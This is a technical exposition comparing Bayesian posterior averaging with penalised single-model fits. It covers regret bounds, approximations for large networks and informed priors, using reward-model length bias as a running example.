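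Brown and colleagues prove that every admissible rule in this problem is a posterior average for some prior, possibly one that does not integrate to 1. A rule is admissible if no other rule has risk at least as low everywhere and strictly lower somewhere. It follows that any plug-in rule whose estimate depends on the data is inadmissible, including penalised ones. This is a strong argument for averaging, but it doesn't establish how much a penalised rule loses, and the figures above suggest that the loss shrinks quickly with more data.

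The choice of prior still matters after averaging. Komaki showed in 2001 that the flat-prior average is itself inadmissible in three or more dimensions, because a prior that favours means near a chosen point gives lower risk. These results all assume Gaussian observations with known variance, where the log-odds and separation problems of logistic regression do not arise.

### Guarantees for arbitrary data

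Stronger results hold without any assumption about where the data come from. Online logistic regression runs for n rounds. In round t, the learner receives an input xₜ with d features and length at most 1, predicts a probability for the label, and then sees the label yₜ. Its regret is its total log loss minus that of the best fixed weight vector w of length at most B, chosen with hindsight. The bound B limits how confident that vector's predictions can be.

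The case of N candidate weight vectors shows why averaging does well. The learner gives each candidate a prior probability of 1/N and predicts with the posterior average in every round. By the chain rule of probability, its total loss is minus the logarithm of the average, over the N candidates, of the likelihood of all n labels. This average is at least 1/N times the likelihood of the best candidate, so the regret is at most log N for any labels and any number of rounds.

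Learning theorists express the property behind this as mixability. A loss ℓ is 1-mixable if, for every probability distribution over predictions u, there is one prediction u* such that E[exp(−ℓ(u, y))] ≤ exp(−ℓ(u*, y)) for every outcome y. The proof for logistic loss takes two lines:

1. exp(−ℓ(u, y)) is the probability that prediction u gives to y, so its expectation is the averaged probability of y.
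2. Let u* be the log-odds of the averaged probability; then exp(−ℓ(u*, y)) equals that expectation, and the condition holds with equality.

Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018) proved in *Logistic Regression* that averaging over all w of length at most B, starting from a uniform prior, has regret of order d log(Bn). They also proved that, for most values of B, no method can remove the logarithmic dependence on B.

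Kakade and Ng, in *Online Bounds for Bayesian Algorithms*, had already given an explicit bound for a Gaussian prior with variance ν² on each weight. For any competitor w*, the extra loss of averaging is at most

‖w*‖²/(2ν²) + (d/2) log(1 + cnν²/d),

where c is the largest curvature of the loss, at most ¼ for logistic loss. To prove it, they compare the average with a learner who draws w once from a narrow Gaussian around w* and keeps it. The average loses at most the KL divergence from this Gaussian to the prior more than that learner does, and the width of the Gaussian can then be chosen to make the bound as small as possible. In effect, averaging pays for how little prior probability lies near good parameter settings. A prior concentrated near them reduces the bound, so the prior and the averaging work together here. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that setting ν² = B²/d in this bound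 gives the same rate as theirs.

Kakade and Ng's bound for the MAP estimate in logistic regression is much weaker. It requires ν to be at most 0.5 and allows the MAP learner four times the competitor's loss plus further terms. If the best w has an average loss of 0.3, the bound guarantees only an average loss of 1.2, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. A weak upper bound doesn't prove that MAP performs badly, but for linear regression they also give an example in which ridge regression does. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, then 100 inputs of 0.1 with output 1 give a ridge estimate of 5 for the weight. If the next input is 1 and its output is 0, ridge regression predicts 5. The posterior average has the same mean but a variance of 1.5 instead of 1, which reduces the squared-error part of the log loss from 12.5 to 8.3.

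### Why a single predictor can do worse

The main argument for averaging over logistic predictors is a lower bound on the regret of choosing a single one. A proper learner must choose one w of length at most B before each round and predict σ(w·xₜ). A penalised fit kept within that length is a proper learner. Hazan, Koren and Levy (2014), in *Logistic Regression*, proved that when B is at least of order log n and there are two or more features, some sequence of examples gives any proper learner a regret of order √(Bn). For fixed d and B, the regret of averaging grows only logarithmically in n.

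Hazan and colleagues build their examples from three inputs in two dimensions. A common input close to the origin always has one label, which favours a large second weight. Two rare inputs further out always have the opposite label, which favours a small second weight. No weight vector w classifies all three correctly, and the best w is confidently wrong about both rare inputs. Logistic loss is almost linear where a prediction is confidently wrong, so a small change in the relative frequency of the two rare inputs moves the best w a long way. A learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² to detect a frequency difference of ε, and with fewer it risks choosing the wrong w. Averaging predictions over many values of w can avoid this because the log-odds of the average need not be linear in the input.

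No logistic model describes the examples used to prove the lower bound. *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2020) explains that if the labels do follow a model in the family, then under standard conditions the maximum likelihood fit has an excess loss of about d/(2n) for large n, and no other method can do better asymptotically. The large advantage of averaging is therefore limited to misspecified data, where Bayesian posteriors can also fail.

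Mourtada and Gaïffas also show that a learner can avoid the lower bound without using a posterior. To predict the label of a new input, their method fits the model twice, once with the input added as a positive example and once as a negative one. It takes the probability that each fit gives its added label, and rescales the two to sum to 1. If the data are three picks of A over B, an unpenalised fit gives A a probability of 1 when a fourth pick of A is added, and gives B a probability of 1/4 when a pick of B is added instead. Rescaling gives A a probability of 1/1.25 = 0.8, the same as the posterior mean under a uniform prior.

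For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, a ridge-penalised version of this method has an excess loss of order (d + B²)/n, even if no linear model is true. This suggests that the important step is to use a predictor outside the set of single linear predictors, and that averaging over a posterior is one way to do this. The method avoids sampling but needs two new fits for every input.

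### What exact averaging costs

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is not practical. Its computation grows as B¹⁸n³⁷, which means about 10¹²⁹ steps for B = 10 and n = 1,000. Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, get the same regret rate with on the order of B³n⁵ steps, or about 10¹⁸ for the same B and n. Their Gaussian prior, with standard deviation B, has no hard boundary, which makes the posterior easier to sample. Their sampler makes random moves guided by the gradient, and accepts or rejects each one so that the samples follow the posterior.

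In experiments on three public datasets, with 2,000 examples each and five random orderings, a constant number of sampling chains was enough, which reduces the computation to about n² steps. When both methods were tuned, the averaged predictor's log loss was about the same as AIOLI's or slightly lower. Both did better than two standard proper methods. AIOLI also goes beyond single linear predictors, but it does no sampling and needs much less computation. Its guaranteed regret is of order dB log n. These results fit the theory, but the datasets are small and the learner's features are fixed, so they are weak evidence about whether sampling would be worth the extra computation in a reward model.

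Di Gennaro and colleagues also work out what averaging does on separable data as the prior becomes very wide. The probability of a label becomes the share of directions that predict it, among all directions of w that separate the training examples. Suppose A wins two comparisons, with feature differences z = (1, 0) and z = (0, 0.5). Every direction between 0 and 90 degrees separates them. For a new comparison with z = (1, −0.8), directions below about 51 degrees predict that A wins, so A's probability is 0.57.

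Without a penalty, gradient descent on the same data converges to the direction with the largest margin, here (1, 2). For this w, w·z is −0.6, so the model predicts that B wins, and the predicted probability of B rises as training continues. Exact averaging can therefore change the predicted winner when the posterior is lopsided, although a Gaussian average centred on the MAP estimate cannot. In the example of three picks of A, there is only one separating direction, so every separating w predicts the same winner and averaging gives no protection.

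Once the prior is wide enough, the total loss of averaging on separable data is at most (d − 1) log(2/γ) plus a term of order log d. Here γ, the margin, is the distance from the best separating boundary to the nearest training input, divided by the length of the longest input. The bound does not depend on the width of the prior.

### What the guarantees leave open for trained networks

All these bounds compare a learner with the best linear predictor on fixed features. If response length is the best available predictor of the judges' picks, a learner with low regret will do about as well as a predictor that relies on length. Low regret therefore doesn't limit how much a learner relies on spurious features. The bounds also cover only log loss on the examples the learner receives, so they don't guarantee that it will correctly rank responses that an optimiser has searched for.

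The number of features matters too. For a last layer with d = 4,096, B = 10 and n = 50,000 comparisons, d log(Bn) is about 54,000 (ignoring constants). The general rate is uninformative at this size, because predicting 0.5 every time loses only about 35,000 in total. With a prior variance of 0.1 per weight, Kakade and Ng's explicit formula limits the extra loss to about 1,045, or 0.02 per comparison. Online gradient descent, a standard proper method, has regret of order B√n, or about 2,200 here, which does not depend on d. The gap between averaging and a single predictor may therefore be modest at realistic sizes, even in the worst case.

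Training the whole network weakens the link further, because the log-odds are no longer linear in the parameters. The chain-rule argument doesn't rely on linearity, so it still holds for exact averaging over any set of networks. But the posterior can have many separate peaks, and the samplers' guarantees depend on it having only one.

### Approximations for large networks

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a network with billions of parameters, so developers replace the posterior with an approximation that is easier to average over.

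The Laplace approximation begins with an ordinary penalised fit ŵ. The next step is to compute the curvature of the negative log posterior there. For logistic regression with a ridge penalty this is the matrix

H = λI + Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where pᵢ is the fitted probability for example i. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. For a new input z, the log-odds have mean m = ŵ·z and variance v = zᵀH⁻¹z, and MacKay's formula turns these into a probability. For a nonlinear network, users generally replace the exact curvature with a version that needs only first derivatives and is never negative in any direction.

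This is impossible for every parameter of a large network. With 7 billion parameters, the covariance matrix would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take about 200 million terabytes to store. The last-layer version treats the rest of the network as fixed. With 4,096 features, its matrix has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 megabytes. Each prediction needs about 17 million extra multiplications, which is negligible next to the several billion per token in the network itself.

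The last-layer version assumes that the features are correct, so it accounts for uncertainty about the weight on a length feature but not about whether the network should have learned a different feature. For an input whose features did not vary at all in training, v is the prior variance, ‖z‖²/λ. A hundredfold change in λ then changes the standard deviation tenfold, so the reported uncertainty depends heavily on a number that developers may have chosen only for its effect on ŵ.

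Low-rank adapters offer an intermediate option. This fine-tuning method freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters in place of 17 million. Adapters on two matrices in each of 32 layers have 4.2 million parameters. A full covariance matrix for these would still take about 70 terabytes, so users treat each layer separately and approximate its covariance by combining two smaller matrices. Computing v for a new text requires the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the adapter weights. This adds a backward pass to each prediction, but the uncertainty then covers some of the changes that fine-tuning made to the features.

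Variational inference fits the approximate posterior during training, usually as an independent Gaussian for each weight with its own mean and standard deviation. At each step, the training program draws a set of weights, computes the loss on a batch, and adjusts the means and standard deviations to maximise the expected log-likelihood minus the KL divergence from the approximation to the prior. This method doubles the number of trained parameters and makes the gradients noisier. Prediction takes several forward passes, each with a different draw of the weights.

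Assuming independent weights can greatly understate uncertainty when features are correlated. In the earlier example dataset, accuracy and number of citations always differ by the same amount. Suppose it has about a hundred comparisons with z = (1, 1), each with a fitted probability of 0.88, and the prior on each weight is standard normal. For a new comparison with z = (1, −1), the Gaussian posterior gives the log-odds a variance of 2, the same as the prior, because the data contain no information about this direction. The best approximation with independent weights gives a variance of 0.18, so it hides the underspecification that averaging was supposed to reveal. *Low Complexity Approximate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Sparse Online Learning* (2021) notes more generally that the true posterior is neither Gaussian nor independent across weights, even if the prior is both.

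SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) estimates the spread of the posterior from the optimiser's path. After ordinary training, the developer continues with a fairly high constant learning rate and saves the weights at regular intervals. The method fits a Gaussian to these snapshots, using the variance of each weight and a small number of shared directions of variation. It then draws perhaps 30 sets of weights and averages their predictions. Training takes somewhat longer, storage grows by one copy of the weights for each saved direction, and prediction takes 30 times as much computation. The width of the Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size, so choosing them implicitly sets the strength of the prior. Reward models trained for only one pass over the data may never reach the stable region that the method assumes.

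Dropout sets a random fraction of a network's units to zero at each training step. To approximate an average over the posterior, the developer leaves dropout on at prediction time and averages several passes. This needs no extra training or storage, and under certain assumptions it is a form of variational inference. But the spread across passes does not shrink as it should when the network is trained on more labels. If dropout removes a feature with probability 0.1 and scales it up otherwise, the feature's contribution has a standard deviation equal to a third of its mean, regardless of the number of labels.

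A deep ensemble multiplies storage and the computation for training and prediction by the number of networks. When the networks' predicted probabilities are averaged, the log loss on any example is at most the mean of their individual losses, because −log is convex. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label, the average is 0.7 and the loss is 0.36, compared with a mean loss of 0.40. The better network alone has a loss of 0.11, so an ensemble can do worse than its best member. The bound holds for any set of networks, whether or not they are samples from a posterior.

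An ensemble of MAP fits is Bayesian in a limited sense. If the posterior has many peaks, training from different seeds finds several of them, and the ensemble approximates the posterior by placing equal weight on each. This approximation doesn't account for how wide each peak is or how much probability it contains. With fixed features and a ridge penalty there is only one peak, so every fully trained member reaches the same ŵ. Ten such fits to the three picks of A would all predict 0.71, even though the posterior variance of d is well above zero.

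For linear regression with Gaussian noise, an ensemble can be modified so that each member is an exact sample from the posterior. Each member is fitted to training outputs with fresh random noise added, and its parameters are penalised for their distance from its own random draw from the prior instead of from zero. For logistic regression and neural networks, this method gives only approximate posterior samples.

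The reward models in an ensemble usually differ only in their fine-tuning seed, because pretraining several large language models is too expensive. Averaging these models cannot remove the errors they share from pretraining, for which Eisenstein and colleagues found evidence.

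## Where an informed prior gets its information

Averaging spreads a prediction over all the weight settings that fit the labels, but only outside information can give a reason to favour one of them. Suppose quality and length are perfectly matched in a reward model's training comparisons, as accuracy and citations were in the earlier example. The labels then fix only the sum of the two weights, here at 2. If two new responses have equal quality but one is 5 units longer, the log-odds that judges prefer the longer one are 5 times the length weight.

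With a standard normal prior on each weight, the MAP estimate splits the sum equally, so the length weight is 1 and the longer response gets a probability of σ(5) = 0.99. The posterior for the length weight has mean 1 and variance 0.5, which gives the log-odds a mean of 5 and a variance of 12.5. Averaging over this posterior with MacKay's formula gives a probability of 0.89.

Now suppose the developer believes length should hardly count, and gives its weight a prior variance of 0.01. The MAP length weight becomes 2 × 0.01/1.01, or about 0.02, and the probability is about 0.52 with or without averaging. The last two columns of the table show the expected log loss on the new pair in two possible worlds, both of which fit the training data perfectly.

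| Prior variance on length, and prediction rule | Probability for the longer response | Loss if length is irrelevant | Loss if its true weight is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, MAP | 0.99 | 2.51 | 0.04 |
| 1, averaged | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.01, either rule | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

If length is irrelevant, averaging removes a good part of the excess loss and the informed prior removes nearly all of it. The prior also changes which response wins under best-of-n sampling, while averaging leaves the mean rewards unchanged. To beat a response that is 5 units longer, a shorter one needs a 5-unit advantage in quality under equal priors, but only 0.05 units under the narrow prior on length.

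### Pretrained weights

The most readily available outside information is in the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning starts from them, but ordinary weight decay then pulls every weight towards zero. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed pulling them back towards their starting values instead. Their penalty, L2-SP (for "starting point"), is

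(α/2)‖w_old − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖w_new‖²,

where w⁰ is the pretrained setting, w_old the weights that the network inherits and w_new the weights of any added layer. The matching prior on the inherited weights is a Gaussian with mean w⁰ instead of 0.

Li and colleagues work out the effect of penalising distance from the pretrained weights when the loss is roughly quadratic. Along a direction in which the training loss has curvature h, the estimate is (h·w* + α·w⁰)/(h + α), where w* is the unpenalised optimum, w⁰ is the pretrained value and α is the strength of the penalty. In directions where the labels provide no information, h is 0 and the weights keep their pretrained values.

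In the example, this is the direction that trades quality against length. If the pretrained weights are 1.5 for quality and 0 for length, the labels raise both by 0.25, and the longer response gets a probability of 0.78. If the pretrained weights are 0 for quality and 1.5 for length, the probability is above 0.999. Centring the prior on pretrained weights therefore helps only to the extent that pretraining balanced quality and length correctly.

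Li and colleagues compared L2-SP with weight decay towards zero on image classifiers. They started both from the same pretrained network and set the penalty strength by cross-validation. L2-SP raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.2% on indoor scenes and from 81.4% to 85.1% on dog breeds. On a general object dataset, it raised accuracy by 2.0 percentage points with 30 training images per class and by 1.1 points with 60. None of these fits involved averaging, so the gains came only from the information in the pretrained weights, w⁰.

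When developers fine-tune a reward model with low-rank adapters, weight decay acts much like a prior centred on the pretrained weights, even if they did not intend it to. It shrinks the matrix product that each adapter adds to the frozen weights, which pulls the network back towards its pretrained state.

Pretraining can also supply the prior's covariance. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) ran SWAG on the pretraining task to get a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, then used N(μ, κΣ) as the prior for the new task. The corresponding penalty, (1/2κ)(w − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(w − μ), is smallest for movement in directions that barely affected the pretraining loss. The factor κ widens the prior because the two tasks differ, and Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues chose it on held-out data. Performance suffered much more when κ was too small than when it was too large.

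Networks were fitted with this prior both by MAP and by sampling, which separates the effect of the prior's information from the effect of averaging over networks. The table shows test error in per cent with 1,000 labels. Standard transfer fits a single network, starting from the pretrained weights.

| Dataset | Standard transfer | Learned prior, MAP | Learned prior, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.8 | 26.8 | 21.6 |
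| CIFAR-100 | 45.5 | 41.1 | 37.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 8.7 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 25.0 | 23.9 | 21.4 |

Both steps helped on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 the information helped about twice as much as the averaging, while on Oxford Pets the averaging helped more. Averaging without the information, by sampling under a zero-mean prior, gave an error of 44.9% on CIFAR-10, worse than a single fit by standard transfer. An ensemble of as many standard transfer fits as there were posterior samples reached 32.3%.

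The learned prior helped less as the number of labels grew. On CIFAR-10, MAP estimation with this prior beat standard transfer learning by 11.7 points with 100 labels, 2.0 points with 10,000 and 0.2 points with 50,000.

The averaged results in the last column may come from a much narrower distribution than the prior and the labels imply, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tuned the sampler's temperature over a range from 1 to 10⁻⁸. A temperature of 1 samples from the posterior itself, and lower values concentrate the samples near its peaks.

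The two studies also seem to disagree about whether the shape of the prior matters. Li and colleagues weighted each parameter's penalty by its Fisher information on the pretraining task, and accuracy did not improve. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that their learned covariance, Σ, worked better than equal variance in all directions. The results probably differ because Fisher weights treat parameters one at a time, whereas Σ includes directions that combine many parameters. Performance rose sharply as Σ gained such directions, then levelled off.

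### Group labels

Pretraining cannot be expected to know which features are spurious in a particular set of labels. A developer who does know can collect examples in which the spurious feature and the label disagree. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, turn such examples into a prior. They divide a labelled dataset into groups by label and spurious attribute, give more weight to the rare groups, and define

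log p(w) = −λ·E[loss at w + ρε] − (τ/2)‖w − μ‖² + constant.

The expectation is over the reweighted examples, and ε is the small change to the weights that raises the loss most. The prior therefore favours weights that do well on rare groups and would still do well if changed slightly.

One of the tests was CelebA, a set of face photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair. Blond men make up 1% of the training data, so a network can do well by treating gender as a clue. After standard training, the network's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately was 46.9%. Retraining only the last layer with the group-aware prior raised this worst-group accuracy to 90.2%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.7%. On Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 93.2%. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge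 whether one sentence contradicts another, it rose from 65.9% to 74.3% with last-layer retraining and to 77.8% with retraining of the whole network.

Rudner and colleagues computed only MAP estimates, so averaging contributed nothing to these results. They compared their method with deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer on group-balanced data with a lasso-type penalty that pulls the weights towards their previous values. This reached 88.3%, 92.9% and 74.7% on the three datasets, very close to the last-layer results with the prior. Most of the gain seems to come from having the group labels at all. The perturbation ε made much difference only on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy was 83.2% without it.

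This information is a prior only in a loose sense, since it consists of further labelled examples, about 1,000 images for Waterbirds and 70,000 sentence pairs for MultiNLI. For length in a reward model, however, the group labels need no extra annotation, because a program can count words and find the comparisons in which the shorter response won. Real preference data contain such comparisons, but the quality-and-length example has none, and reweighting cannot make up for an empty group.

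Unlabelled inputs can also shape a prior, since a developer can narrow it along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary.

### Sparsity priors and ratings from a language model

A sparsity prior expresses the belief that only a few features matter. In the spike-and-slab version, weight j is exactly zero with probability 1 − θⱼ and otherwise comes from a Gaussian, the "slab". The lasso, a penalised counterpart, gives the same penalty to weights of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so sparsity alone doesn't determine which feature to drop in the example. The developer still has to indicate that.

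*LLM-Lasso* (Zhang, Sagan and colleagues, 2025) gets that indication from a language model, which rates the importance cⱼ of each feature from its description. A common form of the penalty is λ Σ |wⱼ|/cⱼ^η, where η controls how much the ratings count. In this example, any η above 0 moves the whole weight onto whichever feature the language model rates higher. The longer response gets a probability of 0.5 if that feature is quality and 0.99995 if it is length.

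Skinner, Guo and Li (2026), in *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, put the ratings into the inclusion probabilities instead:

θⱼ = s·cⱼ^η / (average of cₖ^η over all features),

where s is the expected share of features that matter. Suppose this gives quality an inclusion probability of 0.9 and length 0.1, with a slab variance of 1. Averaging over which features to include then gives the longer response a probability of 0.57. With the two inclusion probabilities swapped, it is 0.98.

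Skinner and colleagues tested the method on unpublished records from five groups of 163 to 265 heart surgery patients, predicting a marker of kidney injury. GPT-5.2 rated more than 1,000 clinical variables from 1 to 5 without seeing the records. With an averaged spike-and-slab model, the ratings lowered the prediction error in all five groups, by 5% on average. With the spike-and-slab lasso, a related model fitted by MAP, the ratings lowered the error in four groups, and by smaller amounts.

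The information therefore helped slightly, both with and without averaging. In four of the five groups, the MAP model without ratings had a lower error than the averaged model with ratings. This suggests that the form of the prior mattered more here than the language model's knowledge. It doesn't show that averaging is harmful, because the two models have different priors as well as different prediction rules. The clinical test included neither a plain lasso nor a rating-weighted one.

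Language models appear better at ranking features than at supplying numbers. When Skinner and colleagues asked a language model for the inclusion probabilities directly, the averaged model's error rose in all five groups, and by half in one of them.

Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024), in *AutoElicit*, had more success with numbers. They asked a language model for its best guess of the mean and standard deviation of each coefficient in a linear model, using 100 differently worded descriptions of the task. Their prior is a weighted mixture of normal distributions, one per answer, p(w) = Σ πₖ N(w; μₖ, σₖ²). They compared it with a standard normal prior on one synthetic and five clinical datasets. Both models were Bayesian, so the gain over the standard normal prior came from the added information. The main comparison did not test a penalised fit with the same information.

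The most convincing result comes from a dataset on urinary tract infections in people with dementia, with 371 labelled days from 78 people. The dataset is private, so the language models cannot have memorised it. Priors elicited from all three models improved accuracy at every training size. With about 15 labels, the elicited prior reached an accuracy that the standard normal prior took another 220 days of the study to match. In the synthetic task, the elicited prior cut the squared error tenfold after five examples, but the prompt included the true equation. On a public heart disease dataset, GPT-3.5 mostly returned standard normal distributions, and its prior made no difference.

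This kind of elicitation requires named features. In a sparse reward model with non-negative weights on named qualities, for example, a researcher can ask a language model whether length or factual accuracy should affect the reward, but not whether the 2,000th entry of a hidden state should, because that entry has no name.

### When the prior is wrong

Some users may prefer longer answers. If the true length weight is 1, the narrow prior gives a log loss of 0.65 on the new pair, compared with 0.04 for the MAP fit under equal priors. More labels of the same kind will not correct the mistake, because they are evidence only that the weights sum to 2.

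Correcting a narrow prior that wrongly holds the length weight near zero takes comparisons that separate length from quality. Suppose the developer collects pairs of equal quality that differ in length by 1 unit, and judges pick the longer response 73% of the time, as a length weight of 1 implies. Each comparison adds at most ¼ to the curvature of the log-posterior, while the prior adds 100. It takes about 450 such comparisons to bring the MAP length weight up to 0.5, half its true value. As a rough rule, a Gaussian prior with variance s² counts for as much as 4/s² such comparisons, so halving the prior standard deviation quadruples the number of labels needed to overturn it.

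The data override a heavy-tailed prior much sooner. A Gaussian prior pulls the weight harder the further it is from the centre, in proportion to the distance, whereas a Cauchy prior's pull weakens once the weight is well outside the prior's scale. After 50 of these comparisons, the MAP length weight is 0.12 under the Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.1, and 0.89 under a Cauchy prior with scale 0.1.

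This flexibility is a disadvantage when length is irrelevant. Before any of the new comparisons arrive, the MAP fit under the Cauchy prior gives the longer response a probability of 0.51, but averaging over the posterior gives it 0.64, because the heavy tail leaves about a fifth of the posterior on length weights above 0.5.

A hierarchical prior treats the reliability of the outside information as another unknown. Suppose the developer gives equal probability to the narrow prior on length and the standard normal prior. Fifty of the new comparisons would reduce the narrow prior's probability to about 1%, and the model would then predict almost as if it used only the standard normal prior.

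However, the original training data already change the weights on the two priors. A sum of 2 is 1.9 times as likely under the wider prior, so the narrow prior's weight falls from 50% to 35%, and the averaged probability for the longer response is about 0.76. This happens whether or not length matters, since the training data are the same in both cases. Capstick and colleagues suggest using the ratio of these likelihoods, called the Bayes factor, to choose between an elicited prior and an uninformative one. In the example, it would favour discarding the prior on length even if that prior were right.

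Skinner and colleagues tested whether a hierarchical prior protects against bad ratings. Their prior gives a probability of one half to η = 0, the value at which the ratings have no effect. They simulated data with 1,000 features, 20 of which mattered, and varied the ratings from random to perfect. With 100 examples and no ratings, the error in the averaged model's coefficients was 29.8. Good ratings reduced it to about a quarter of that, and random ratings changed it by at most 0.1.

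The rating-weighted lasso gained about as much from good ratings, but with mediocre ones its errors were up to 1.64 times those of the plain lasso. In one such setting it included 36% of the irrelevant features that had top ratings and never included a relevant feature with the lowest rating. It too could have ignored the ratings, because cross-validation could choose η = 0, but Skinner and colleagues suspect that ratings of moderate quality mislead cross-validation.

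The difference in robustness seems to come from how each method sets η, and perhaps from using the ratings only to decide whether a feature enters the model. Averaging doesn't explain it, because the spike-and-slab lasso, a MAP fit with the same prior on η, was just as stable.

The errors in these simulated ratings were random, however. A language model might overrate length for the same reason as the judges who labelled the data. Its ratings would then agree with the labels, so a prior that discounts ratings when they conflict with the data would not discount these.

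## When no model in the family is true

The strongest results for averaging assume that the true parameters come from the stated prior, which implies that some parameter setting reproduces the process that made the labels. If no setting does, the model is misspecified. The regret bounds for online logistic regression still limit log loss in that case, but an averaged prediction with low log loss can be poor by other measures.

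With n examples, the log-likelihoods of two parameter settings differ by about n times the difference in their expected log losses. Under regularity conditions, the posterior therefore concentrates on the setting with the lowest expected log loss. Its predictions also have the smallest KL divergence from the true label probabilities, so statisticians call it KL-optimal.

The Bradley-Terry model is misspecified when judges disagree systematically. Suppose half of the judges ignore length and the other half give it a weight of 2. If two responses of equal quality differ in length by g units, a randomly chosen judge prefers the longer one with probability ¼ + ½σ(2g). This probability is 0.69 when g = 1 and about 0.75 when g = 3, and it never exceeds 0.75. A Bradley-Terry model with a single length weight w predicts σ(wg), which approaches 1 as g grows if w is positive.

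If every training comparison has a gap of 1, the posterior concentrates on w = 0.80, which gives a probability of 0.92 at a gap of 3. After 10,000 comparisons the posterior standard deviation of w is about 0.02, so averaging over the posterior still gives 0.92. If every training comparison has a gap of 3, the posterior concentrates on w = 0.36. The best w therefore depends on the training inputs, whereas in a correct model it would be the same for any mixture of inputs. This makes covariate shift more damaging than it would be in a correct model.

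Disagreement can also erase a preference from the fitted model. Suppose a third of the judges rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The KL-optimal rewards are all equal, so more labels only concentrate the posterior on a 50% preference probability for every comparison.

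### A regression in which averaging overfits

In these examples, the posterior at least finds the best setting in the family. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, showed that in a simple linear regression the posterior can fail to find that setting over a long range of sample sizes. Their 2014 technical report with the same title describes the experiments at greater length.

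A coin toss determined how each data point was generated. On heads, all the features and the outcome were exactly zero. On tails, the features were standard normal, and the outcome was 0.1 times the sum of the first four features plus noise with variance 1/20. The candidate models used the first p features, for p from 0 to 50, and the Bayesian fit averaged over all of them. Every model wrongly assumed that the noise had the same variance at all inputs. However, the four-feature model contained the true regression function, which was KL-optimal when combined with a noise variance of 1/40.

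When there were no zero points and the noise variance was 1/40 everywhere, the standard posterior did very well. Including the zero points made it shift to larger and larger models as data accumulated, even though those points lay exactly on the correct line. Over the first 100 examples, its squared error was about three times that of the best model, and it was also overconfident about its accuracy. It recovered later, but this took much longer with 100 candidate features than with 50. Bayesian ridge regression on all 50 features had the same problem.

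This happens because the predictive variance depends on the input. It equals the noise variance plus a term for uncertainty about the coefficients, which is zero when all features are zero. A posterior spread over many coefficient values can therefore give narrower predictions at those inputs than elsewhere, which no single model in the family can do.

As a rough calculation, suppose a predictor has variance 1/400 at the zero points and 1/20 elsewhere, but its regression line doubles the squared error on the other points from 0.05 to 0.10. Its average log loss is −0.83, still lower than the KL-optimal model's −0.43. (Log loss can be negative when the outcome is continuous.) The averaged prediction can therefore meet its guarantee on log loss even when its regression line is badly wrong.

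Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data. It is also a sign that the model or prior may be wrong. In one run, after about 90 examples, the averaged prediction led the best model by a margin that would have had a probability below e^(−30) if both had been right. They still recommend the standard posterior to anyone who wants only a low log loss, because it did well by that measure.

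### A learning rate below one

Their repair raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

p_η(w | data) ∝ p(w) · p(data | w)^η.

This is the ordinary posterior when η = 1 and the prior when η = 0. In ridge regression, the posterior mean equals the ordinary ridge estimate with the penalty multiplied by 1/η. In a version of the experiment with polynomial features and 100 data points, the method gave η ≈ 0.4, which makes the penalty 2.5 times as large.

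The method of choosing η mattered a great deal. Marginal likelihood gave values too close to 1, and leave-one-out cross-validation on the log loss of the averaged prediction also failed badly. Both methods favour hypercompression. Cross-validation on squared error, applied to η in the model-averaging experiment, worked about as well as Grünwald and van Ommen's own method. They point out that, for ridge regression with a fixed noise variance, one version of their method is nearly the same as the usual practice of tuning the penalty by cross-validation on squared error. That version performed excellently, so an ordinary penalised fit tuned this way would probably have avoided most of the trouble.

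Cross-validation chose the number of features less well with η fixed at 1. Leave-one-out cross-validation often kept too many features, and tenfold cross-validation found the right number only later.

Their method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order. Before each new example, it computes the posterior from the earlier examples for each candidate η, then records the expected log loss when a single parameter setting drawn from that posterior predicts the new example. It chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Because a single setting cannot benefit from averaging predictions across settings, the total is low only if the posterior contains settings that predict well individually. SafeBayes performed far better than the standard posterior when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right. In ridge regression it performed better even with a correct model, because the prior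 was much too wide for the true coefficients.

There is also a theoretical reason why a small η works. Let w̃ be the KL-optimal setting and p* the true distribution. For small enough η, the generalised posterior is identical to an ordinary posterior for a different model, in which setting w has density

p*(x, y) · [p(y | x, w) / p(y | x, w̃)]^η.

At w = w̃ the ratio is 1, so this model contains the true distribution and the usual convergence theorems apply. However, learning is slower by a factor of roughly 1/η.

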